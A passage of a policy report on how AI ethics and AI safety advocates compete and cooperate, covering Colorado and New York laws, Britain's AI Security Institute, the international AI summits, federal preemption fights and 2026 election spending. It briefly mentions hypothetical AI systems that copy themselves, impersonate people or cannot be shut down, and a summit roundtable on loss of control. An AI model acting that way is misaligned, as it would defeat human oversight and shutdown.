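### Colorado and New York

Colorado, which has no law on catastrophic risk, offers a comparison. In May 2024 it passed the country's first broad law on AI discrimination in jobs, housing, health care and other important decisions. The law would have required developers and users of AI systems involved in these decisions to take reasonable steps against discrimination, a legal obligation known as a duty of care. It never took effect. On 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that drops the duty of care, according to Ropes & Gray's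 *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026).

Colorado's new AI law requires documentation and notices, and gives people certain rights when an automated tool materially influences a decision about them. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI delays it.

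EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) reports that Polis expressed reservations when he signed the original law and that legislators tried and failed to amend it in 2025. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* describes years of negotiation between groups that wanted consumer protection and companies worried about cost. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) adds the Trump administration's efforts to override state AI laws. None of these accounts mentions competition from AI safety. Colorado narrowed its law for much the same reasons that California's AB 1018 stalled, which suggests that AB 1018 would have struggled even without SB 53.

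New York's main law on catastrophic risk, the RAISE Act, has a similar history. The legislature passed the act, which covers developers of the most advanced models, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", and signed it that December only after legislators had agreed to changes. The amendments, which she signed in March 2026, bring it closer to SB 53, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as Colorado's new law. New York had already passed laws on automated decisions by state agencies in 2024 and on companion chatbots in 2025.

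In all three states, broad duties on companies met strong resistance whichever harm they addressed, while requirements to publish or disclose information had a better chance of passing. California ended up with SB 53 instead of SB 1047, RAISE was brought closer to SB 53, and Colorado replaced a duty of care with notices. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, found a similar pattern earlier. They surveyed 129 state legislative offices and studied AI laws passed in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois between 2019 and 2022. Agreement was common at first but narrowed as lobbying became better coordinated and legislators moved from mild measures to stricter ones. SB 947 and SB 1119 are exceptions, but both had unusually strong political backing, with unions pressing for one and worried parents a natural constituency for the other.

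### How many laws of each kind?

Laws on catastrophic risk are a tiny share of state AI laws. Stanford University's AI Index counted 49 state AI laws in 2023 and 131 in 2024, all before SB 53, the first law of its kind in the country. The National Conference of State Legislatures had counted about 100 more measures by the middle of 2025, before that year's two laws on catastrophic risk, SB 53 and RAISE, became law.

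| Year | State AI laws | Laws on catastrophic risk from advanced models | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 49 | 0 | 0% |
| 2024 | 131 | 0 | 0% |
| 2025 | At least 100 | 2 | 2% at most |

The other 98% or more were not all about present harms, since many state AI laws set up task forces or promote the technology. Still, Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* says most state AI laws and proposals deal with bias, discrimination or deceiving consumers, and treats RAISE as unusual.

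California's laws give a rough idea of the balance in 2026. *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes 13 changes in the laws Newsom signed on the last day. One of the 13 (about 8%), on gene synthesis, concerns catastrophic risk, and most of the others deal with present harms such as workplace surveillance, deepfakes and biased medical software. The list leaves out SB 813 and AB 1405, which Newsom had signed earlier, so the share concerning catastrophic risk was probably higher for the whole year.

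Congress has passed too few laws of either kind for percentages to be meaningful. In 2025 it passed the Take It Down Act, which addresses a present harm, and it doesn't appear to have passed a comparable law on catastrophic risk.

Counting laws also has limits. A law that forbids surveillance tools in workplace bathrooms counts as much as AB 1018 would have, although AB 1018 covered housing, credit, schools and insurance. Many laws also serve more than one purpose. To account for this, *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) scores each text on five aims, including civil rights and safety, instead of assigning it to one. A tally weighted by the number of people protected would look worse for AI ethics, because its broadest bills failed or were narrowed. But the broadest bill on catastrophic risk, SB 1047, also failed.

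### Britain's AI Safety Institute drops bias

The British government set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to test advanced models. Its main concerns were dangerous capabilities and loss of control, but it also planned to study effects on society, including bias. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech, and would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body close to AI ethics, objected to the removal of bias from the institute's remit.

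This looks like displacement, because the institute, a public body with one budget, worked on both agendas and only AI ethics was later dropped. AI safety advocates had also helped shape the institute from the start, and many of its staff came from their field. Their influence probably explains why bias was a minor part of its work to begin with.

It doesn't explain the timing. The institute had studied both subjects for over a year, and AI safety groups had not publicly demanded that it drop either. But the governments of Britain and the United States had changed. Labour had taken office in July 2024 and wanted AI to speed up economic growth. The Trump administration, which was hostile to official work on bias and to the language of "safety", had just come to power. Kyle announced the new name three days after both countries declined to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit. In June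 2025 the institute's American counterpart also dropped "safety" from its name.

In July 2025 Kyle also pressed the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, to focus on defence and national security. AI safety advocates had no obvious part in that. The simpler explanation is that he wanted security work from both institutes.

It is less certain how much AI ethics lost. Kyle said that "the work of the AI Security Institute won't change", which implies that little work on bias was under way. Without AI safety's influence, the institute might never have existed, and the government might have had no team testing advanced models for bias. But catastrophic risks, unlike discrimination, could be recast as a matter of national security, so AI ethics' place in the institute was less secure than AI safety's when the government's priorities changed.

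## Who gets a seat at international AI summits?

Governments and companies take most of the seats at international AI summits, and AI safety and AI ethics groups share the few that remain. The series began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 and continued in Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. Catastrophic risk was the main topic at the first summit but a minor one by the third. Present harms then got more space on the programme, but rights groups gained no more access to the leaders who made the decisions.

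### The guest lists for Bletchley Park and Seoul

Britain planned its AI Safety Summit as a small meeting of about 100 people. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit: confirmed attendees* (2023) lists 120 governments and organisations besides the host, 46 of them under "academia and civil society". That heading includes AI ethics and AI safety groups along with universities and think tanks. The table regroups the names and adds Britain, and does the same for the shorter list in the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit: participants list* (2024).

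| Type of participant | Bletchley Park | Seoul |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | 28 | 20 |
| Companies and industry bodies | 37 | 17 |
| Universities, academies and their institutes | 24 | 4 |
| AI safety groups and funders | 9 | 2 |
| AI ethics and rights groups and funders | 8 | 2 |
| Other think tanks and research bodies | 8 | 2 |
| Multilateral organisations | 7 | 3 |
| **Total** | **121** | **50** |

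The AI safety groups at Bletchley Park included Open Philanthropy, the Future of Life Institute and the Centre for the Governance of AI. The AI ethics groups included AI Now, the Algorithmic Justice League and the Ada Lovelace Institute. The government listed Apollo Research, Conjecture and the Omidyar Group as industry, but they fit better in these rows because the first two work on AI safety and the third funds AI ethics. Some classifications are debatable. For example, RAND is among the think tanks, although Open Philanthropy had paid for much of its AI work.

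AI safety groups had nine of the 121 places at Britain's AI Safety Summit and AI ethics groups had eight. The university places don't obviously favour either side. They included Yoshua Bengio's institute, Mila, but also the universities of Deborah Raji and of Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament who is critical of the power of technology companies. Even if AI ethics groups had received all 17 places, they would have had fewer than half as many as the companies. Half of the industry bodies had their headquarters in the United States, according to UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023).

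Trade unions and the big human-rights organisations had a stronger complaint. Cantwell-Corn reports in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* that, two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations and experts told Prime Minister Rishi Sunak it was a "missed opportunity". They objected that the event was closed and focused too much on speculative risks, when algorithms were already getting people fired and unfairly profiling them for loans. The signatories included Britain's Trades Union Congress, the American AFL-CIO, Amnesty International and Privacy International, none of which is on the guest list. AI Now and Mozilla also signed, although both had places at the summit. The summit included specialists who study harm to workers, but no organisation that workers had chosen to represent them.

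### Why Britain concentrated on catastrophic risk

Delegates spent part of the first day in four roundtables on risk. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023: Roundtable Chairs' Summaries* (2023) records their conclusions:

- **Misuse.** The best models made it slightly easier for unskilled attackers to carry out cyberattacks or design biological and chemical weapons.
- **Unpredictable advances.** Models would probably go on surprising their makers, so developers needed to test new ones rigorously and in secure conditions.
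- **Loss of control.** Existing models posed no existential risk, but the evidence was too thin to rule it out for later ones.
- **Integration into society.** AI threatened democracy, civil rights and fairness, and governments should make better use of the laws they already had.

Three of the four roundtables were mainly about catastrophic risks or the advances that might lead to them. Schaake chaired the fourth, which was mainly about AI ethics. Four more then discussed what companies, national governments, the international community and scientists should do.

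The UK government gave a reason for this balance before the summit. Its *AI Safety Summit: introduction* (2023) said that misinformation, bias and mass automation were "best addressed by the existing international processes" and by each country's own policies. It said the summit should not duplicate work at the OECD, the Council of Europe and the G7.

That division of labour isn't fair, because the forums don't carry equal weight. The AI Now Institute points out that technology executives who attend the summits "studiously" ignore other international forums. A campaigner could raise bias at the OECD without ever being heard by the head of OpenAI. Catastrophic risk did take agenda space from present harms at Bletchley Park, and Britain, the host, said openly that it meant to focus on catastrophic risk. It is much less clear that a summit on present harms would have taken place instead. Britain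 called the summit because of concern about the most advanced models, and without that concern there might have been no later summits in Paris and New Delhi.

On the second day Sunak met a "small group of governments, companies and experts" (UK government, *AI Safety Summit: day 1 and 2 programme*, 2023) that included Amba Kak of AI Now. She warned about the concentration of power in a few companies and told the leaders that she was "one of woefully few civil society voices in the room" (Kak, *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2*, 2023). The day's main agreement was on testing models for safety. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) names ten countries, the European Union and ten companies as parties, but no group from either the AI ethics or the AI safety camp.

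Some of the guests also published their own statement, the *Post-Summit Civil Society Communique* (2023), which asked governments to prioritise regulating well-established harms and to require independent testing at every stage of an AI system's development and use. Seven organisations and five individuals signed it, including the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which works on extreme risks. The two camps therefore overlapped even at the summit where the divide between them seemed sharpest.

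### Seoul added subjects and cut places

The summits' official names show how the hosts' priorities changed, from an AI Safety Summit to an AI Action Summit in Paris and an AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. Seoul's was simply the AI Seoul Summit.

| Summit | Reported size | Main subjects | How leaders met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | About 100 people | Misuse and loss of control | In a small group with companies and a few experts |
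| Seoul, 2024 | 50 governments and organisations | Safety, innovation and inclusion | Online, with selected companies |
| Paris, 2025 | Over 1,000 people | Adoption, work, culture and public-interest AI | Behind closed doors on the second day |
| New Delhi, 2026 | 600,000 people | Development, access to AI and investment | With executives, on a day closed to civil society |

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the Seoul summit. Ministers spent one session on safety and another on wider harms from AI, including lost jobs, energy use, misinformation and bias, according to the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit: day 1 and 2 programme* (2024). Present harms therefore had a more secure place on the agenda than at Bletchley Park.

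Seoul's published guest list is less than half as long as Bletchley Park's. CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit* says that Seoul followed Bletchley's invitation list, but that may be roughly true only of governments. AI Now, the Algorithmic Justice League and Mozilla are missing from the Seoul list, as are Open Philanthropy, the Center for AI Safety and the Centre for the Governance of AI. The ethics and safety camps' combined share of places fell from 14% to 8%, while the companies' share rose from 31% to 34%.

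Inclusion was one of the official themes of the 2024 AI Seoul Summit. But six Korean organisations, including a lawyers' association and a digital-rights network, complained in Minbyun's *Statement of Korean Civil Society on the 2024 AI Seoul Summit* (2024) that groups critical of their government's AI policy "were not even invited". They also said that the organisers hadn't properly disclosed who was taking part.

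### Paris disappointed both camps

France wanted a summit about using AI and investing in it. Of the five themes in the French foreign ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025), the future of work and public-interest AI were closest to the concerns of AI ethics. The 61 countries and regional blocs that signed the final declaration agreed to set up a network of observatories to study AI's effect on jobs, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. The summit also launched Current AI, a funding initiative for public-interest AI. The digital-rights organisation Access Now welcomed the initiative in its *AI Action Summit* but regretted that the summit had not put human rights at its centre.

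More than 800 people from companies, universities and non-profits joined preparatory groups for the AI Action Summit from the summer of 2024, but getting into the summit itself was harder. DFRLab's *At the AI Action Summit, bragging rights for hosts* (2025) reports that civil society organisations struggled to obtain tickets and that governments did not deal directly with other participants on the first day. Just before the summit opened, Amnesty International (2025) called civil society's part in the main agenda "wholly inadequate". AI Now's two directors attended as delegates but thought that industry and governments were setting the terms of the AI race in private conversations elsewhere (Kak and Myers West).

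AI safety groups lost more. Safety, which had given the summit series its original name, disappeared from the official documents, and discussion of losing control of AI moved to side events. Bengio presented the first International AI Safety Report at several of them. The Future of Life Institute urged countries not to sign the declaration because it was too vague.

Both camps called the Paris summit a "missed opportunity", the phrase rights groups had used about Bletchley Park. Anthropic used it because leaders had paid too little attention to security risks and to the coming upheaval in the labour market. Three Oxford academics used it in their title, although they were glad to see the end of Bletchley Park's talk of existential threats (Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, in *The Paris AI Summit*). Writing for the rights group AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp said in *AI Action Summit in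 Paris* that the summit had failed to challenge the technology industry's belief that bigger is better.

France, by contrast, got much of what it wanted. It announced over €109 billion in promised investment.

### New Delhi opened the doors

India's summit was the first in the series to be held in a developing country and the first that was not invitation-only. Officials expected 250,000 people and recorded 600,000, according to Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026). Before the summit, seven working groups prepared subjects ranging from economic growth to "safe and trusted AI". India chaired all seven, with co-chairs from other countries, according to the Carnegie Endowment.

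The most detailed account of the programme comes from the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital-rights group that often opposes the government. *India's 'AI Impact Summit' Promises Little More Than Spectacle*, by its founder, Gupta (2026), reports an analysis of 793 public events. Government bodies helped organise about 40% of them, and multinational companies and industry associations another 35%. Chief executives had a roundtable and leaders had a plenary, but unions and human-rights defenders had no equivalent. Words such as "surveillance", "discrimination" and "caste" were mostly missing from the titles of the high-level sessions.

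These figures leave about 25% of the programme, or some 200 events, for universities, civil society and everyone else. Bletchley Park had eight roundtables and a panel in total, so rights groups very probably had more sessions in New Delhi than at any earlier summit, but their share was still small and their sessions had less prestige. The percentages are approximate, and Gupta published them the day before the summit began, so they reflect the planned programme, not attendance.

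Attendees' reports support his view of who mattered. *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organisers did not let civil society groups in on the day Prime Minister Narendra Modi spoke to heads of state and senior executives. *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, Brookings Institution, 2026) describes a panel at which Alondra Nelson criticised this exclusion. The organisers had scheduled the panel for the last session of the last day, in a distant room. The summit also coincided with Chinese New Year and the start of Ramadan, which kept some people away.

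Several of these witnesses had an interest in a bigger role for civil society. Hickok works for the Global Network Initiative, which ran events in New Delhi, and Okolo had signed the guests' statement at Bletchley Park. But Hickok and colleagues also credit India with creating more ways for researchers and civil society groups to take part, particularly those from developing countries. They complain that organisers increasingly invite civil society to speak but rarely let it help set the agenda or make decisions.

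Side events show both parts of that complaint. The Global Network Initiative paid for four dozen academics and campaigners to travel to New Delhi. It hosted close to 300 people on the first day and over 400, from more than 55 countries, on the second. The larger event had official recognition, and governments and companies sent people to it, so it was a chance to meet officials. The leaders' declaration still said little about human rights, according to Hickok and colleagues, and created no way to check whether anyone kept their promises. Amnesty International's *AI Impact Summit failed to rein in destructive practices of governments* (2026) said that world leaders had praised India's technology while the harm it did to marginalised communities was "papered over".

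### Who took the space?

After the Bletchley Park summit, AI safety lost its central place and rights groups gained on the agenda, where jobs, bias and public-interest AI all became more prominent. Such a gain would be expected if AI safety had been keeping AI ethics out, and it is the best evidence in the summits' record that attention to catastrophic risk had been displacing attention to present harms.

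Access to leaders did not match a summit's focus or overall openness. An AI Now speaker was in the room with Sunak at Bletchley, the summit most focused on catastrophic risk, while New Delhi, the most open of the four, excluded civil society on the equivalent day. Seoul cut places for both AI safety and AI ethics groups. The two camps ended up in much the same position, and Alanoca and Okolo observe that side events have become established meeting places for both.

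Companies and host governments dominated the summits. Sinha (2026) argues in *India's AI Summit Could Prove to be New Delhi's Lost Opportunity* that France and India ran their summits as trade events, mainly to bring in investment. India expected to attract more than $200 billion over the following two years. A host that wants investment has good reason to seat a chief executive beside the prime minister rather than someone who will criticise that executive.

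The comparison has limits because more than the hosts changed. The Trump administration took office three weeks before the Paris summit, and its vice-president, JD Vance, used the summit to attack European regulation. A summit still focused on catastrophic risk might have shut out rights groups in 2025 as well. The Bletchley Park summit may even have helped them, since AI Now thinks the summit's emphasis on existential risk provoked a debate that turned attention back to existing harms.

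AI Now also asks whether groups like itself should attend at all. It believes that campaigners have more power in national politics and in local disputes over data centres. For a group with ten staff, a week in New Delhi and the months of preparation before it take time away from that work. If AI Now is right, a small organisation could lose more influence by attending than it gains.

### Geneva, the United Nations and the G20

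Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva in 2027. In April 2026, Hickok and colleagues reported that the United Arab Emirates had announced plans to co-host it and to hold the 2028 summit, though nobody had confirmed this. No guest list seems to have been published. The series has no secretariat or rules on participation, so each host decides whom to invite, and a group that attended one summit has to seek a place again at the next. Geneva is also one of the most expensive cities in the world, which favours organisations with large travel budgets.

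The United Nations has written rules for choosing the members of its scientific panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in August 2025 along with a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Assembly appoints 40 experts recommended by the secretary-general, who serve as individuals and assess evidence. Specialists in catastrophic risk and in discrimination could both sit on the panel, but neither camp has reserved places. Because the number of seats is fixed, the two camps can compete directly for them.

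The Dialogue is for governments, but companies, researchers and civil society also take part. The Assembly chose to hold the Dialogue's first session in Geneva alongside AI for Good, an annual summit run by the UN's telecommunications agency. According to Alanoca and Okolo, almost half of the speakers at AI for Good in 2025 came from technology companies, and the organisers censored the AI researcher Abeba Birhane. Holding a meeting at a UN venue therefore doesn't by itself protect critics from the problems of the Paris and New Delhi summits.

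On 30 November 2026 British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The G20's members are 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union, so neither AI ethics groups nor AI safety groups will have a vote. Non-members usually make their case through advisory groups, including those for business, civil society and labour. If Britain keeps that arrangement, unions will have the formal channel they lacked at Bletchley Park, while AI safety groups will have to share the civil society channel with Amnesty and other organisations.

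## When do the two sides work together, and against whom?

AI ethics and AI safety groups work together mainly to stop the federal government from overriding state AI laws. Their opponents are large AI companies, technology investors and the Trump administration. A broad federal ban on state AI laws would eliminate protections against both present harms and catastrophic risks, and each camp would lose more from it than it has plausibly lost to the other. The alliance is weaker when the two camps have to agree on what a federal law should say, and a bill that protected only one side's state laws could split them.

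### The ban that the Senate struck out

Preemption usually replaces state laws with a federal one, but the first big attempt to preempt state AI laws offered no replacement. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. In the Senate, Ted Cruz's version made certain subsidies for broadband or AI infrastructure available only to states that complied with the ban.

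*Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) reports that supporters of the ban said a patchwork of state laws would slow American companies in their competition with China. Sam Altman of OpenAI told Cruz it was hard to imagine complying with 50 sets of rules. The industry wasn't united, because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed the ban in the New York Times. Most Republican governors also opposed it, as did parents whose children had died after online harm.

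MacKenzie reports in *Senate Votes Down AI Law Moratorium in Reconciliation Bill* that Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that works on both present harms and catastrophic risks, helped organise more than 130 groups and 260 state legislators against the ban. Data & Society, Access Now and the civil-rights organisation NAACP signed the groups' letter to the Senate, as did the Future of Life Institute and Encode. Many other signatories were child-safety groups. The letter discussed children, artists and consumers but did not mention catastrophe, so AI safety groups joined a campaign about present harms.

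Cruz nearly split the opposition with an exemption. He and Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee agreed to shorten the ban to five years and exempt laws on child safety and on imitating artists' voices, a priority for Nashville's music industry. But the exemption covered only laws that placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Any law written to control chatbots places some burden on them, so a company could have challenged almost any of the supposedly protected laws in court.

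Blackburn abandoned the deal and joined Democrat Maria Cantwell in an amendment to remove the whole ban. The amendment passed 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025. The margin makes the opposition look stronger than it was, since even Cruz voted for the amendment once his deal had collapsed. He said the compromise would have "passed easily" if Blackburn had stayed with it. He had an interest in saying so, but until a few hours before the vote, the ban's critics also thought it might survive.

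### Orders, drafts and bills since then

Republican leaders next considered putting preemption into the annual defence bill. In November 2025, the progressive advocacy group Demand Progress brought together more than 250 organisations to oppose this, including Mozilla, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and Friends of the Earth. Congress left preemption out of the bill.

President Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December. A president can't cancel a state law by order, so the order works indirectly. It set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money. EPIC, the privacy group, has contested each of the administration's moves, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed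 a statement that federal regulation could override laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. EPIC replied that the commission has no power to preempt state law.

Congress has considered narrower versions. The table shows what each proposal would take from the states and what it would leave them or give them in return.

| Proposal | State laws affected | Exemption or exchange | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
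| Cruz's ban, June 2025 | Most AI laws, for ten years | Subsidies for states that comply | Senate removed it |
| Cruz–Blackburn deal, June 2025 | Most AI laws, for five years | Limited exemption for children and artists | Blackburn withdrew |
| Executive order, December 2025 | Laws the administration calls onerous | None for existing laws on discrimination or catastrophic risk | In force, but no court has endorsed it |
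| Great American AI Act, June 2026 draft | Laws on AI development, for three years | Audits of leading developers twice a year | House Democrats rejected it |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties on developers in three areas | National rules in the same areas | Awaiting a vote |

The Great American AI Act draft offered a possible trade of one camp's aims for the other's, because AI safety groups could have accepted its three-year freeze on state consumer protections in return for audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that unions and consumer advocates opposed the draft despite the audits. At least one safety group also said the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state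 laws* (2026).

The FRONTIER Act, from Jay Obernolte, Lori Trahan and others, shifts more of the risk to AI safety groups. It would stop states from adding duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, the areas that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover. It would exempt general laws, protections for minors, and rules for the companies and agencies that use AI. Most civil-rights law would therefore remain in force, while AI safety groups would give up stricter state rules in exchange for national ones. AI ethics groups could still lose some state protections, because courts might treat a law that made developers test hiring software for bias as an audit requirement.

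In November 2026 Trahan proposed turning the bill into a floor. If federal law required one audit a year, a state could still require two, which a ceiling would prohibit. A floor would suit both camps, but courts or regulators would have to decide which laws are "more protective". For instance, a state might require faster incident reports than federal law does, but from fewer companies.

None of the 11 AI bills that House committees approved in summer 2026 had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Democrats won control of Congress that November, which makes a broad ban much less likely. But a bill will generally still need 60 votes in the Senate and either Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Londono (2026), of the libertarian Cato Institute, argues in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible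 Approach* that this favours light regulation. These hurdles also mean that Democrats who want a federal law will probably need Republican support, and preemption is the obvious concession to offer.

The camps may disagree about whether to make that offer. Public First Action, a group close to AI safety, opposes preemption "without a strong federal standard", in the words of Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (2026). A civil-rights group has less reason to accept preemption in return for a federal standard that covers only the most advanced models.

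### The money in the 2026 elections

Preemption was also the main policy difference between the two networks of super PACs that fought over AI in the 2026 congressional elections. Leading the Future wants light regulation and one national rulebook, while Public First wants stronger safeguards. Among Leading the Future's biggest donors were the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to a tracker cited in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

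Fundraising totals for the networks don't match their election spending:

- **Leading the Future** had raised more than $75 million by June, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). Common Dreams gives $125 million. The larger figure may include promises, some of which never arrived. Brockman withdrew a planned second $25 million, partly because of a revolt inside OpenAI.
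- **Public First Action**, the non-profit in the rival network, said in June that it had raised more than $80 million (Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026)).
- **Anthropic** has given Public First Action $40 million of its money in two donations, and says neither can be used to influence an election (Anthropic (2026)).

Anthropic's condition matters less than it seems, because a group that receives $40 million for public education can shift its other donations from that work to elections. Amodei has also given $1 million of his own money to the network.

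A separate analysis, which Curi reported in October, found that AI safety groups and individual donors, including researchers at OpenAI and Redwood Research, had spent $48 million on candidates who favoured regulation. That figure may overlap with Public First's spending, so adding it to the $79 million could count some money twice. One donor, the cryptocurrency investor Jacob Eliosoff, said he decided to give after seeing Leading the Future's early fundraising. He feared that candidates would stay silent about AI if a rich opponent could punish them for speaking. If he is typical, the industry's fundraising led some safety donors to give money they would otherwise have kept out of politics.

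No rights group seems to have run a comparable fund. Much of the AI ethics field consists of US charities, which may not support or oppose candidates, however much money foundations give them. Demand Progress instead built a website that tracks Leading the Future's spending. AI safety therefore has a way to reach politicians that AI ethics mostly lacks, but the two sides are not competing for the same donations.

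The biggest contest was the June Democratic primary for a House seat in New York City. Alex Bores, who co-wrote the RAISE Act, had about $15 million of support from Public First and faced more than $8.1 million of spending by Leading the Future. He lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result is weak evidence of whether voters wanted regulation. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) puts the two networks' spending on this race at $21.3 million, which is slightly less than Stan's figures imply but still about 42% of everything they spent in the primaries.

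Leading the Future then became more cautious. It spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats. In its largest effort in a competitive race, its affiliates spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Most Republicans whom either network supported in the closest races also lost. On the same day, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

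Industry money therefore bought less than either camp had feared, but safety money can't be credited for that. Democrats did well generally, and anger about data centres, a present harm to the people living near them, helped them more visibly than fear of catastrophe did. There was a smaller sign of the same mood in Utah, where Doug Fiefia, a Republican, won his June race for the state Senate after resisting White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026).

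Safety money also divided people who favour regulation. The Guardrails Alliance, a group backed by technology workers, raised $11.7 million and opposed some Democrats. Other Democrats warned that this could help elect Republicans who were less likely to regulate AI.

### The "doomer industrial complex"

In late 2025, David Sacks accused AI safety's donors of manufacturing public distrust of AI and called them a "Doomer Industrial Complex". He also accused Anthropic of using fear to obtain rules that would burden smaller rivals. Trump's allies renewed the attack in 2026 and also ridiculed effective altruism. Olson writes that Taylor Budowich, a former White House official, circulated a 2010 blog post in which Amodei had called an adult's death "perhaps 2 or 3 times worse" than an infant's.

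The charge against the donors has some force because the same few people pay for research, fellowships, journalism and campaigns. A legislator who hears warnings from a think tank, an adviser and a reporter may not realise that all three depend on one funder. But the donors' money doesn't explain public distrust well. In the Seismic Foundation's survey, messages about jobs and children persuaded people much more than messages about extinction. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a consumer-advocacy group, told Sledge that companies had underestimated how much people despise data centres and AI systems "no one asked for". He also mentioned the companies' own warnings that AI might "kill us all", which didn't need philanthropic money to reach the public.

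Amodei answered the charge about smaller rivals by pointing to SB 53, which Anthropic had supported. The bill's main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so start-ups are exempt from them. That is a good reply for SB 53, but a future licensing law could work differently.

The AI ethics advocates who had criticised the same donors in 2023 thought safety money was leading to too few rules for large companies, while Sacks thought it was leading to too many. Those advocates would gain little if Sacks got his way, because the administration he served was also trying to defeat laws against algorithmic discrimination. Cruz had blamed the failure of his ban partly on groups that wanted to "mandate woke AI".

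### Appeals and a lawsuit

The two sides have also supported the same public appeals. In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asked governments to agree on international limits by the end of 2026. Its organisers included the French Center for AI Safety. They suggested bans on mass surveillance and on AI systems that impersonate people, copy themselves or can't be shut down by humans. The call leaves the final list to governments, so a person who cares about only one of these bans can sign, but this also makes the call hard to carry out. Governments do not appear to have reached such an agreement by early December 2026.

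The Future of Life Institute's statement on superintelligence, published a month later, went further, calling for a ban on developing AI that outperforms people at essentially all cognitive tasks until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Its stated concerns included extinction and the loss of jobs, civil liberties and dignity. Its signatories ranged from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton to Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist. Although the stated concerns were broad, a ban on superintelligence would do nothing about the face-recognition software that police already use.

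Signing a statement takes almost no effort, so a lawsuit is better evidence that a group has changed its priorities. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. According to Claims Journal, the plaintiffs want to block further development of the most advanced models under California's unfair business practices laws, and cite company leaders' own warnings of a threat to humanity. Public Citizen, which helped hold the 2023 congressional briefing on AI and civil rights, now uses an argument that many in AI ethics once called a distraction.

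The defendants include Anthropic, which pays for much of the campaign against preemption. A group can therefore side with Anthropic in Congress and oppose it in court. Public Citizen can manage this, but it would be awkward for an organisation that depends on Anthropic's money.

### Where they still disagree

Joint campaigns are easiest to sustain when their only aim is to stop something. A civil-rights lawyer and a biosecurity researcher can both oppose Cruz's ban without agreeing on what should follow it. To write a law together, they need shared definitions and priorities, and each side doubts the other's. People in AI ethics make the distraction argument against AI safety. Roytburg and Miller describe an opposing "scoping argument", common among engineers, that a call for justice or inclusion is too general to build into a model or test.

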